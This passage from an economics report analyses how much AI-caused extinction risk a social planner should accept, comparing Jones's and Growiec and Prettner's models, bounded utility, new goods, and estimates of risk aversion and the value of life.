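Other extinction risks limit how far patience can lower r. If those risks came to 0.1% a year, r would be at least 0.1% even for a planner who gave every generation equal weight. Patience has a very different effect if AI lengthens lives, because the ceiling on utility from consumption does not limit the benefit of living longer.

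### When nobody knows which benefit to expect

In practice, a planner would not know in advance whether AI would bring a level jump, faster growth or a singularity. The cutoff then depends on the average of the possible welfare totals, weighted by their probabilities:

δ* = 1 − W₀ / (p₁ × W₁ + p₂ × W₂ + p₃ × W₃).

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a successful AI doubles consumption once, a 30% chance that it raises growth to 10% and a 10% chance that it brings an immediate singularity. At γ = 2, these benefits add 12.5, 16.7 and 25 to welfare. The average gain is

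0.6 × 12.5 + 0.3 × 16.7 + 0.1 × 25 = 15,

so the cutoff is 15 / 340 = 4.4%. If the planner ruled out a singularity and gave its 10% to the doubling instead, the cutoff would be 4.1%. At γ = 2, people can therefore disagree widely about the chance of a singularity and still agree on how much risk to accept.

With log utility, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is 19% if the singularity is ruled out. If the singularity has any probability above zero, average welfare is infinite, so the other two possibilities no longer affect the decision.

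This happens only if the singularity lasts. With log utility, the climb towards infinite consumption is worth a finite amount, because the logarithm rises slowly. Infinite welfare comes entirely from the time people spend with infinite consumption afterwards. On the 20-year path described earlier, where growth starts at 5% a year, the cutoff would be 3.3% if consumption fell back to its ordinary trend at the moment it became infinite.

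Economists mostly expect modest benefits from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they give exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance, and even in that scenario they do not predict 10% growth. According to a summary of the survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), they expect rapid progress to bring GDP growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025.

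As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 14% chance that AI permanently adds 1.1 percentage points to growth and an 86% chance that it adds nothing. The planner would accept a 0.2% extinction risk at γ = 2 and a 1.1% risk with log utility. But the log result holds only if the planner gives a lasting singularity a probability of exactly zero.

### When the largest benefits bring the largest risks

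The calculations so far apply the same extinction risk to every form of benefit. But Jones expects the most beneficial AI to be the most dangerous as well. "Maybe those two things go together," he told SIEPR.

The example can account for this by giving each benefit its own risk. The risks in the next table are invented for illustration, and the last two columns are for γ = 2.

| Benefit | Chance | Extinction risk | Net gain in welfare | Contribution to the average |
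|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption doubles once | 60% | 0% | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Growth rises to 10% | 30% | 5% | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Immediate singularity | 10% | 20% | −45 | −4.5 |

The average extinction risk is 3.5%, below the cutoff of 4.4%, and adopting AI adds 2.9 to expected welfare, so a planner who had to accept or reject AI as a whole would adopt it. But all of the benefit comes from the safe and modest form of AI, and the other two forms reduce welfare. If the planner could adopt the modest form and stop there, the expected gain would be 7.5, more than twice as much. Being able to stop is therefore worth more than the possibility of a singularity when the ceiling on utility is nearby.

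A planner who can already get a benefit safely should also accept much less risk for a larger one. At γ = 2, a planner who could safely double consumption would accept an extinction risk of at most 3.6% to make consumption infinite instead. One who could safely raise it tenfold would accept only 0.7%. With log utility, a planner would give up a safe doubling for permanent 10% growth even at a 30% risk of extinction.

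Faster growth can also be a reason for caution when society can learn about the danger before using a technology widely. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models this case and finds that the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then more quickly. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gain, a technology that could bring faster growth should spread more slowly. Jones's planner cannot respond this way, because the choice is permanent and all the risk comes at once.

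AI's largest benefits and risks may go together but arrive at different times. If weak links delay the benefits but not the dangers, as Jones warns, society would have to decide how much risk to accept decades before the benefits arrived. At γ = 2, a 25-year wait for 10% growth cuts the acceptable risk by more than half.

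## Is utility really bounded?

The low cutoffs at γ = 2 and γ = 3 depend on utility having a ceiling only slightly above today's level. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have argued about such ceilings for almost three centuries, usually when discussing gambling.

### The case for a ceiling

The oldest argument for a ceiling comes from a game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, then pays the player $2 if that took one toss, $4 if it took two, $8 if it took three, and so on. The chance that the game lasts n tosses is 1/2^n and the prize is 2^n, so the expected winnings are

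1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...,

which has no limit. A player who cared only about expected winnings would pay any price to play, despite having only a one in four chance of winning more than $4.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes two solutions that the mathematician Cramér proposed in 1728. The first puts a ceiling on utility, so that to a sensible person 20 million coins are worth no more than 10 million. In the second, each extra coin is worth less than the last but never becomes worthless. Daniel Bernoulli developed the second idea in 1738, using the logarithm of wealth. With log utility, and ignoring the player's other money, the St. Petersburg game is worth the same as a guaranteed $4.

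In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger argued that larger prizes bring the paradox back. If the prize for n tosses is e^(2^n) dollars, its logarithm is 2^n, and the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. The same method works against any utility function without a ceiling, because some prize is always large enough to make up for its low probability. Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argues that Menger made mathematical errors and that his argument does not rule out log utility. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that the proof can be repaired.

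Menger's point is easy to check in Jones's model. Suppose a successful AI has a one in two chance of multiplying consumption by e² (about 7), a one in four chance of multiplying it by e⁴ (55), a one in eight chance of multiplying it by e⁸ (about 3,000), and so on. Every possible outcome is finite, so there is no singularity. Expected welfare is still infinite with log utility, and the planner accepts any extinction risk short of certainty. At γ = 2 the cutoff is 6.7%. (The cutoffs in this section are this report's own arithmetic, using the baseline calibration.)

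No real economy could provide such prizes. If consumption could rise at most 10^80-fold, the cutoff with log utility would be 55%. But that cutoff applies only if the planner is certain of the limit. If there is any chance that the prizes are genuine, the expected utility of playing is infinite.

The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1970 that a rational person's utility must have a ceiling. His argument relies on an axiom of decision theory called continuity, which says that if B is better than A and worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The risk cutoff is the extinction risk at which the gamble on AI is exactly as good as life without it, and no such cutoff exists if AI has infinite expected welfare. The planner then prefers the gamble if there is any chance of survival, and life without AI if there is none. Anyone who accepts continuity for every gamble,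 including those with infinitely many possible prizes, therefore has to accept a ceiling, though someone who thinks AI could be infinitely valuable will reject the axiom instead.

Jones's less formal reason for preferring a γ above 1 is that log utility's answer for a singularity is "unappealing". Rejecting an assumption because it leads to such an answer is reasonable, but a distant ceiling barely changes the answer, as the 93% cutoff at γ = 1.01 showed. The ceiling has to be close to today's utility to give cautious answers, and the St Petersburg paradox gives no reason to expect that, because any ceiling would resolve it, however high. In *The Petersburg Paradox*, Seidl (2012) accepts that only a ceiling avoids the paradox but finds no justification for one in how people behave.

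### What a ceiling commits the planner to

Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) explains why many philosophers are uncomfortable with ceilings on utility. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. The next ticket gives 100 years, again with a slightly lower chance of working, and so on. Each exchange looks worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

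There are three options, and none is attractive. A "reckless" person always accepts a tiny increase in risk for a vastly larger prize. A "timid" person refuses at least one such exchange. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. For anyone who maximises expected value, being timid is the same as having a ceiling on utility.

Jones's planner is timid about consumption when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, a planner who could safely make everyone a thousand times richer would refuse infinite consumption if it brought an extinction risk of more than 1 in 14,000. That does not seem foolish, since with 8 billion people alive that risk means about 570,000 expected deaths, and it is hard to say what people who were already a thousand times richer would do with the extra money. Timidity is harder to defend when the gain is more years of happy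 life, as in the devil's offer.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) raises another problem, that timid choices can depend on remote events that nobody can affect. If the total value of the world has a ceiling, a new benefit adds less when the total is already high. Whether to take a risk today could then depend on how many ancient Egyptians had happy lives. This objection does not apply to Jones's model, because its ceiling limits what one person can get from one year's consumption, and the planner adds up these amounts across people and years. Past lives add the same total to both options and cancel out.

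However, because welfare is added up across people, a ceiling on each person's utility from consumption only partly protects against Menger's argument. Suppose an AI has a one in two chance of doubling the number of people who will ever live, a one in four chance of quadrupling it, and so on. Expected welfare is then infinite at any γ. To rule this out, the planner would need a ceiling on total welfare, and the objection about ancient Egypt would apply after all.

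A planner could instead ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, because a healthy 56-year-old man has about that chance of dying within the next day and does not worry about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people's habits do not show what is rational. In the AI version of Menger's game, Buffon's threshold would lower the cutoff with log utility only to 65%, and it would not help at all if the planner gave a singularity a 1% chance.

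### New goods can raise the ceiling

Utility might level off for any fixed set of goods and still have no permanent ceiling. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would probably find that each extra horse adds less to wellbeing than the last, and that no number of horses could raise wellbeing above some ceiling. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with horses alone. If wellbeing depended only on the amount consumed, the American would have to be consuming more than an infinite amount.

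Trammell argues that the right way to judge the benefit of a million horses is to imagine a middle-class member of a Horde in which everyone has a million horses. Genghis Khan would also enjoy being the most powerful person in the world, but Trammell attributes that benefit to his rank rather than his horses.

In Trammell's model, people spread total consumption C evenly over L kinds of goods and add up the utility from each. If γ = 2 and each good can provide at most one unit of utility, the total is

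U = L × (1 − L / C).

With horses alone, L is 1, so six horses give a utility of 0.83 and infinitely many give 1. Two units each of three different goods give 3 × (1 − 3/6) = 1.5, which is more than infinitely many horses give. The upper bound on utility is L, so it rises with every new kind of good.

A new product raises the ceiling only if it does something that no quantity of the old ones could. A loaf of bread twice the usual size does not raise it, because people could already buy two loaves. *When GDP Misleads*, a set of slides by Trammell and Jones (2026), gives the example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died in 1836 of an infection for which nobody had yet invented a cure.

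New goods can greatly change the risk worth accepting. The next table applies Trammell's model to the baseline calibration at γ = 2, with L set to 1 today. A successful AI makes consumption of every good infinite at once and may also add new kinds of goods. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and nobody invents new goods.

| Kinds of goods after AI | Ceiling on utility | Cutoff for a singularity |
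|---|---|---|
| No new ones | 7 | 7.1% |
| 10% more | 7.7 | 16% |
| 50% more | 10.5 | 38% |
| Twice as many | 14 | 54% |

A 10% wider range of goods more than doubles the acceptable risk. The table overstates the effect, because a society without AI would also invent new goods. Suppose the range of goods grows by 1% a year without AI. If AI raises consumption growth to 10% but does not speed up the arrival of new goods, the cutoff is 5.8%, close to the original 4.9%. If AI also makes the range grow by 1.5% a year, the cutoff is 53%. If the range grows by 2% a year, as fast as the planner discounts the future, welfare is infinite and the planner accepts any risk short of certainty, as a planner with log utility would, even though γ = 2.

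These results depend on each new good adding as much utility as the one before. If each added only half as much as the last, utility would again have a permanent ceiling, though a higher one. Trammell's argument makes a fixed ceiling doubtful, but it does not establish that utility can rise without limit.

AI might also bring abundance without much novelty. *Secular Satiation* (Saint-Paul, 2017) models an economy in which people can have enough of any one good but never enough variety. A social planner would always introduce more goods, because satiated people lose almost no wellbeing when resources are moved away from existing goods, and they gain from a new one. But markets may fail to do this, because prices reflect what the old goods cost to make, not how little people value having more of them, and the economy can then get stuck with plenty of the goods it already has.

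Saint-Paul cites some evidence that people become satiated. A study of household spending found that in many categories, spending stops rising with income above some level. Spending on leisure services followed this pattern in 1968 but not later, probably because the category had come to include more kinds of leisure.

### Inferring living standards from the value of life

If new goods have been raising the ceiling, living standards should have improved by more than consumption figures suggest. Trammell and Jones test this with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, expressed per life saved. Someone who dies loses all their remaining lifetime utility, W. Dividing W by the marginal utility of consumption, u′, converts it into money:

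VSL = W / u′, so W = VSL × u′.

Nobody can observe u′, but saving decisions reveal how fast it changes. If people can earn interest at rate i and discount their own future at rate ρ, they save until u′ falls by i − ρ a year. The growth rate of lifetime utility is therefore

growth of the VSL + ρ − i.

From 1940 to 2024, the VSL in the United States grew by 6.0% a year before adjusting for inflation. With an interest rate of 4.7% and ρ at 1%, this implies that lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. Another way of estimating the VSL gives a fivefold rise. The usual method, which applies a utility function with a fixed ceiling to 2% consumption growth, gives only a doubling. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods have raised the ceiling.

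The evidence for this is weak so far. Over 84 years, an interest rate one percentage point higher would reduce the fivefold rise to a roughly twofold one, the same as the usual method gives. The timing is also odd, because in the baseline estimate all the gains came before 1980, and lifetime utility then fell by 0.5% a year, or about a fifth in total. Few people would say that American lives became a fifth worse during the decades that brought personal computers, the internet and better medicine. Poor VSL data are a more likely explanation, especially as the figures up to 1980 and the figure for 2024 come from different sources. The slides are marked as preliminary, and Trammell and Jones say better measurements are needed.

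### Why GDP may miss new goods

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Trammell argues that comparing possible futures by their GDP can also give the wrong answer. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on music, so GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. GDP eventually ends up far lower than it would have been without the invention, even though people have just as much food and also have music.

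Better price statistics would not solve this problem. Statisticians could try to value a new good by asking how much extra income would make up for not having it. In the Golden Horde no amount would be enough, because even a person with infinite income could buy only horses.

Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025) makes an earlier version of the argument. In a comment on it, Jess Riedel objects that the argument doesn't depend on new goods. The same slowdown could happen with goods that have always existed, if people want more of the slow-growing ones as they get richer. Riedel also doubts that all human wants have limits. Some people may want to build planet-sized computers or explore other galaxies, and more output would stay valuable to them.

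Trammell agrees that GDP is a good guide to prosperity in many comparisons. Richer countries are generally better places to live than poorer ones, and most countries are better places to live than they were a century ago. But GDP is a less reliable guide when comparing different paths that technology could take from the same starting point, which is the comparison Jones's planner has to make.

A forecast of AI's effect on GDP may therefore be a poor guide to how much risk to accept. At γ = 2, permanent growth of 10% in the quantity of existing goods justifies an extinction risk of 4.9%. In Trammell's model, if there were no new goods without AI, an AI that immediately widened the range of goods by 50% would justify a risk of 31%, even though consumption growth would stay at 2%.

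### Estimates of γ from work, saving and happiness

For a fixed set of goods, the upper bound on utility depends on γ. Economists have estimated γ in several ways, with very different results.

One way to estimate γ is to look at how working hours respond to wages. If extra money quickly lost its value, people would work much less when their wages rose. Raj Chetty's *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006) finds that they do not, and concludes that γ is about 1 and no higher than 2.

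Saving behaviour suggests higher values of γ. If γ is low, people should be willing to postpone spending when interest rates rise. Robert Hall, in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (1988), found that they hardly respond, which implies a γ of 10 or more. Tomas Havranek's *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (2015) combines 2,735 estimates and corrects for selective publication of results. For people who own financial assets, the corrected average implies a γ of about 2.5 to 3.3.

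A third group of studies looks at attitudes to risk. *Relative Risk Aversion*, a meta-analysis by Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), covers 1,021 estimates. After a similar correction, the average γ is about 1 in economic research and between 2 and 7 in finance.

Surveys of happiness measure the effect of income on wellbeing more directly. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, in *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), used surveys from more than 50 countries and estimated γ at 1.26. But people answer on a scale with a highest score. Someone who has already answered 10 out of 10 cannot report becoming happier, so reported happiness has a ceiling even if wellbeing does not.

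New goods may explain some of the disagreement. Trammell points out that investors demand a large reward for holding shares instead of bonds, which suggests a high γ. Yet people also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, at interest rates that suggest a low one. If people expect new things to buy, this makes sense. In Trammell's model the interest rate is

i = ρ + γ × (growth of consumption − growth in the range of goods).

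With an interest rate of 3%, a ρ of 1% and consumption growth of 2%, an economist who ignored new goods would estimate γ at 1. If the range of goods grows by 1% a year, the true value is 2. But this cannot explain why Hall and Havranek, who studied how people respond to changes in interest rates, also found a high γ for saving.

### How the value of life rises with income

The VSL offers a test that is closer to the planner's choice, because it measures how people trade consumption against the risk of death. The money value of a year of life is u(c) / u′(c). When consumption rises by 1%, two things happen. Utility rises by u′(c) × c / u(c) per cent, which is 1/v. Marginal utility falls by γ per cent, so each unit of utility is worth more money. The value of a year of life therefore rises by

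γ + 1/v per cent.

When v = 6, this income elasticity is 1.17 with log utility, 2.17 at γ = 2 and 3.17 at γ = 3. The VSL covers all remaining years of life, and allowing for expected growth of 2% a year lowers the first two figures to 1.14 and 2.08.

If v is 6, γ = 2 requires an elasticity of 2.17, and most published estimates are well below that. Trammell and Jones report that meta-analyses put the elasticity between 0.7 and 1.5. Viscusi and Masterman's *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) estimates it at 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and slightly above 1 in other countries. With the same v, an elasticity of 0.7 implies a γ of about 0.5, and 1.5 implies about 1.3.

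Historical data give a similar result. Trammell and Jones's inflation-adjusted figures for the VSL grew by 2.2% a year from 1940 to 2024, a sixfold rise. If consumption grew by 2% a year, the VSL should have risen about sevenfold with log utility and 43-fold at γ = 2. The model fails at γ = 3 because it gives a year of life negative utility when consumption is below 28% of today's American average, so most Americans' lives in 1940 would not have been worth living.

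However, the historical record does not rule out γ = 2 if the range of goods has been growing. In Trammell's model, if that range grows as fast as consumption, then whatever γ is, the value of a year of life rises in proportion to consumption. An elasticity near 1 over time could therefore mean that γ is close to 1, or that γ is higher and new goods keep raising the ceiling. Neither possibility supports a fixed ceiling just above today's utility.

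Comparing people who live at the same time avoids this ambiguity, since they can buy the same goods. But most of these estimates come from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, and workers may misjudge small risks. The estimated elasticity can also be too low if people expect income differences to be temporary, because the VSL depends on what they expect to consume over their whole lives.

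The next table shows the extinction risk that each estimate of γ would justify for an immediate singularity, assuming no new goods.

| Evidence | Implied γ | Cutoff for a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours (Chetty) | About 1, at most 2 | Any risk short of certainty, down to 7.1% |
| Saving (Hall) | 10 or more | 0.2% or less |
| Saving by owners of financial assets (Havranek) | 2.5 to 3.3 | 4.0% to 2.0% |
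| Attitudes to risk, economics (Elminejad and colleagues) | About 1 | Close to certainty |
| Attitudes to risk, finance (Elminejad and colleagues) | 2 to 7 | 7.1% to 0.4% |
| Reported happiness (Layard and colleagues) | 1.26 | 31% |
| Income elasticity of the VSL (Trammell and Jones) | 0.5 to 1.3 | Any risk short of certainty, down to 25% |

The estimates from happiness and the VSL deserve the most weight, because the planner has to compare how much better life becomes as people get richer with the loss from dying. They suggest a γ between about 1 and 1.5, the range where the cutoff for a singularity is most sensitive to γ.

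### Why the data cannot settle the question

CRRA utility uses a single number, γ, to describe how much people dislike financial risk, how willing they are to postpone spending, and how quickly extra consumption stops improving their lives. But people might accept low interest rates because they are patient or cautious, not because more money would do little for them. An accurate estimate of γ from saving or investment behaviour could therefore be the wrong one to use in a decision about extinction.

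Even a perfect estimate would cover only the incomes people have today. Jones notes that living standards in the United States are about 50 times those in the least developed countries, but acceptable risk depends on utility at incomes far above that range. Suppose that utility is exactly logarithmic until consumption reaches 100 times today's American average, and that further consumption makes no one better off. Researchers could not distinguish this from log utility without a ceiling by surveying ordinary households. Yet the cutoff for a singularity would be 34%, whereas without the ceiling any risk short of certainty would be acceptable.

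A few people already consume far more than 100 times the average. Trammell and Jones suggest that an extra dollar may be worth almost nothing to Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos. If so, utility from today's goods levels off. But billionaires can buy only what already exists, as was true of Rothschild in 1836, so we can learn little from them about the value of goods that AI might invent.

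## What a year of life is worth, and why two models disagree

The acceptable extinction risk depends on v, the value of a year of life, as well as on γ, so two models with the same γ can give very different results. At γ = 2, the planner in Jones's model accepts a 4.9% risk in return for growth of 10% a year, while the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model accepts a risk of only about 1 in 90,000 in return for growth of 30% a year.

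### How Jones arrives at v = 6

Jones starts from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, which means each person would pay $100 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Jones notes that US government agencies routinely use figures of about this size, or higher, in safety policy.

The calculation applies this figure to a 40-year-old who can expect to live for another 40 years:

$10,000,000 / 40 = $250,000 for each year of life.

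With average consumption of $40,000, that is 6.25 years of consumption, which Jones rounds to 6.

Other reasonable inputs give somewhat different answers. In the 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones keeps the $10 million but uses consumption of $56,000, the US figure for 2023. The rest of a 40-year-old's life is then worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 for each remaining year. Dividing by 40 assumes that people today value a year of old age as much as the coming year. If they instead discount later years at 1% a year, v rises from 6.25 to 7.6. The 2025 paper also tests values of life from half to one and a half times the standard figure, which would put v between about 3 and 9.

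The next table shows the risk that permanent 10% growth would justify at several values of v. (Unless a sentence names another source, the calculations in this section are this report's own. They use the baseline calibration except where they follow Growiec and Prettner's assumptions.)

| Value of a year of life (v) | Log utility | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 17% | 8.7% |
| 4.5 | 42% | 13% | 6.3% |
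| 6 | 36% | 10% | 4.9% |
| 9 | 29% | 7.3% | 3.4% |

Tripling v cuts the acceptable risk by less than two-thirds, even at γ = 2. Within this range, uncertainty about v matters less than uncertainty about γ.

Governments sometimes spend as if lives were worth much less than in Jones (2025). *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a discussion of that paper, roughly estimates that about $3 billion of US spending on asteroid defence lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 12 in a million over ten years. With 340 million Americans, that comes to about 4,000 expected lives saved, at roughly $0.75 million each. Under Jones's method, each life would be valued at $7.5 million.

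A value of life this low would put v below 1, meaning that people would not give up a year's consumption for a year of life. Jones, citing the economist Sherwin Rosen, points out that this makes little sense, since people have to be alive to consume anything. Chevalier suggests that spending may instead be low because the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge and because each country can benefit from what others spend. Asteroid budgets are therefore a poor guide to v. They do support Chevalier's broader point that the VSL measures what people pay to reduce their own risk of death, which may differ from what a society will pay to prevent extinction.

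### Growiec and Prettner's results

Growiec and Prettner's planner faces the same choice as Jones's, but with a different utility function:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

or log C when γ = 1. Utility is zero at C = 1, the subsistence level below which people die, so C measures consumption as a multiple of that level.

Their Table 3 gives the highest one-off risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, it is 45% with log utility, 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% at γ = 2. (One passage in the paper prints the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

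Their April 2026 revision treats γ = 1.5 as the realistic case. An earlier version used γ = 2 and reported that the planner would tolerate a risk of no more than 1 in 100,000. Lowering γ from 2 to 1.5 raised the tolerated risk more than 200-fold.

They also consider extinction that comes later. At γ = 1.5, the planner would reject an AI that was certain to cause extinction unless the extinction came at least 196 years after AI took control. The planner would accept extinction that late because, at a discount rate of 3%, welfare 196 years from now counts for only 0.28% as much as welfare today, so losing everything after that date is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. If the yearly danger instead kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never adopt AI.

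Growiec and Prettner then ask how much consumption the planner would give up for safety if AI development could not be stopped. Even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption that grows by 30% a year rises eightfold in seven years, so giving up 87.5% of it for ever only means being seven years behind on the same path. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

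### Where the difference comes from

Growiec and Prettner write that they use today's consumption as the starting value of C, but they do not print the number. Their results reveal it. With log utility, faster growth adds (0.30 − 0.0175) / 0.03² = 313.9 to welfare. Total welfare with AI is log C / 0.03 + 0.30 / 0.03². The cutoff is the ratio of the two:

0.4536 = 313.9 / (log C / 0.03 + 333.3).

Solving this gives log C = 10.76, so C is about 47,000. The same value reproduces the cutoffs at γ = 1.5 and γ = 2 and the 87.5% payment for safety. This value of C is inferred here and does not appear in the paper.

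It implies that people today consume 47,000 times the subsistence level. The number looks like average yearly consumption in dollars, since it lies between the two figures Jones uses. If so, the model in effect sets subsistence at $1 a year.

With this utility function, the value of a year of life is

v = (C^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ − 1),

or log C when γ = 1. At C = 47,000, v is 11 with log utility, 430 at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 at γ = 2. Jones keeps v at 6 and adjusts the constant in the utility function whenever γ changes. Growiec and Prettner keep the subsistence point fixed, so raising γ also makes life far more valuable.

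At γ = 2, the benefit of AI is the same under both methods. Measured in years of today's consumption, raising growth from 1.75% to 30% is worth

1 / (0.03 + 0.0175) − 1 / (0.03 + 0.30) = 18 years.

The methods differ in the value of the future that adoption puts at risk. When v is 47,000, that future is worth about 1.6 million years of consumption, so the cutoff is 18 / 1.6 million, or about 0.001%. When v is 6, it is worth 230 years of consumption, so the cutoff is 18 / 230, or about 8%.

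The table repeats the calculation for all three values of γ, keeping Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates. The third column assumes people today consume 50 times the subsistence level. That is about the gap Jones reports between living standards in the United States and the least developed countries, where people do survive.

| γ | Growiec and Prettner's result | Consumption at 50 times subsistence | v = 6 |
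|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 45% (v = 11) | 68% (v = 3.9) | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% (v = 430) | 8.8% (v = 12) | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% (v = 47,000) | 1.1% (v = 49) | 7.8% |

A more plausible subsistence level raises the acceptable risk at γ = 2 almost a thousandfold. The choice of method makes much less difference under log utility, because even a very large number has a small logarithm.

### Which value of life is better supported

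Jones's method has much better support because it matches how people trade money against danger. If the 47,000 is in dollars, Growiec and Prettner's γ = 2 case implies that a year of life is worth $2.2 billion and 40 years are worth $88 billion. Someone who valued life this highly would pay $880 to avoid a 1 in 100 million risk of death, compared with 10 cents at the standard VSL of $10 million. At γ = 1.5 the implied VSL is about $800 million, 80 times the standard figure. With log utility it is $20 million, only twice the standard figure, so their 45% result is reasonably consistent with evidence on the value of life, but their far lower cutoffs at γ = 1.5 and γ = 2 are not.

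However, their method has one important advantage over Jones's, which is that it always counts life above subsistence as worth living. Even at γ = 2, Jones's utility function is negative for anyone who consumes less than one-seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this implies that the lives of people in the poorest countries are worse than death.

This flaw does not affect the calculation for an average American, because it uses only the value of life at today's US consumption and how utility changes as consumption rises above that level. The flaw becomes serious when the planner must also count poor people.

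A single CRRA curve can avoid both problems only if γ is fairly low. Suppose v must be 6 for Americans and utility must not be negative for people who consume one-fiftieth as much. Then (50^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ − 1) must be at most 6, so γ can be at most about 1.2. At γ = 1.2, the planner would accept a 20% risk for permanent 10% growth and a 38% risk for an immediate singularity. This limit assumes that γ is the same at every income. If utility flattens more quickly once people are rich, γ could still be 2 or more over the range that matters for AI.

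### Rich and poor

Since v rises with consumption when γ is 1 or more, the acceptable risk depends on how rich people are. At γ = 2, Jones's formula is v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to the US average. A year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the average and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average.

The table below shows how much risk people at different levels of consumption would accept if AI raised everyone's consumption growth from 2% to 10%.

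| Yearly consumption | Log utility | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 42% | 22% | 21% |
| $20,000 | 39% | 15% | 10% |
| $40,000 (US average) | 36% | 10% | 4.9% |
| $80,000 | 34% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| $400,000 | 30% | 3.1% | 0.5% |

Poorer people have the same utility function as everyone else but more to gain from growth, so they can accept more risk without being reckless or caring less about their lives. But extinction would kill everyone, so a society cannot give each group the level of risk it prefers. If half the population consumed $20,000 and the other half $80,000, a planner with γ = 2 would accept a risk of 6.1%. This is more than twice what the richer half would choose but well below the 10% that the poorer half would accept.

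Evidence from Europe suggests that the differences may be small. Chevalier reports that GDP per person and VSL estimates are both about half as high in Europe as in the United States. If consumption is also half as high, v is about the same in both places. Under Jones's formula, a year of life in Europe should be worth 44% as much as in the United States with log utility, 31% at γ = 1.5 and 21% at γ = 2. The observed ratio of about one-half is closest to the 44% predicted by log utility, under which income has little effect on acceptable risk.

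Poor countries would also have to share in the gains. If most of the income from AI went to its owners in rich countries, people elsewhere would face the same extinction risk for a much smaller benefit. If poor countries did expect large gains, restrictions on AI could be hard to maintain. Chevalier warns that when rich countries restrict AI to reduce the danger, countries that need immediate growth more may respond by taking more risk.

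### Developers and the public

The people who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the people who would share the consequences. Jones told SIEPR that entrepreneurs who design AI may not have "the average person's risk tolerance". In slides from October 2025, Jones wrote "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" next to the finding that a planner with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that AI company leaders are less risk-averse than average, given their past business successes, and that competition may also push them to take the gamble.

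According to Growiec and Prettner, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have all mentioned chances of catastrophe of roughly 10–25% and have continued to develop AI. Continuing does not by itself show that they have unusual preferences. With v = 6, an average American with a γ between about 1.1 and 1.5 would accept a risk of that size for permanent 10% growth, and many estimates of γ for ordinary people are in that range.

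The leaders' wealth makes their choice harder to explain. At γ = 1.5, someone who consumes 100 times the US average should accept a risk of only about 1% for the same growth, compared with 26% under log utility. Rich developers who knowingly take a 10–25% risk might therefore have an unusually low γ, but they might also expect to gain much more from AI than other people will, or believe that a rival would build it if they stopped. In the last case, stopping would not remove the danger, so we can infer little from their decision to continue about how much extinction risk they would accept if they could prevent it.

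Growiec and Prettner suggest that a γ of 1 or less could partly represent a world in which a few risk-tolerant people make the decision. Such a γ may help to predict what will happen, but it is a poor basis for deciding what should, because a planner who used it would be applying the developers' tolerance for risk to everyone else's lives.

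## Benefits that do not arrive as consumption

At γ = 2, infinite consumption raises the utility of a year of life from 6 to 7, while an extra year of life at today's consumption adds 6. An AI that helped people live longer could therefore be worth far more than one that only made them richer. Jones calls this a key exception to the paper's cautious results, and suggests that an AI able to raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease.

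### Why longer lives escape the ceiling

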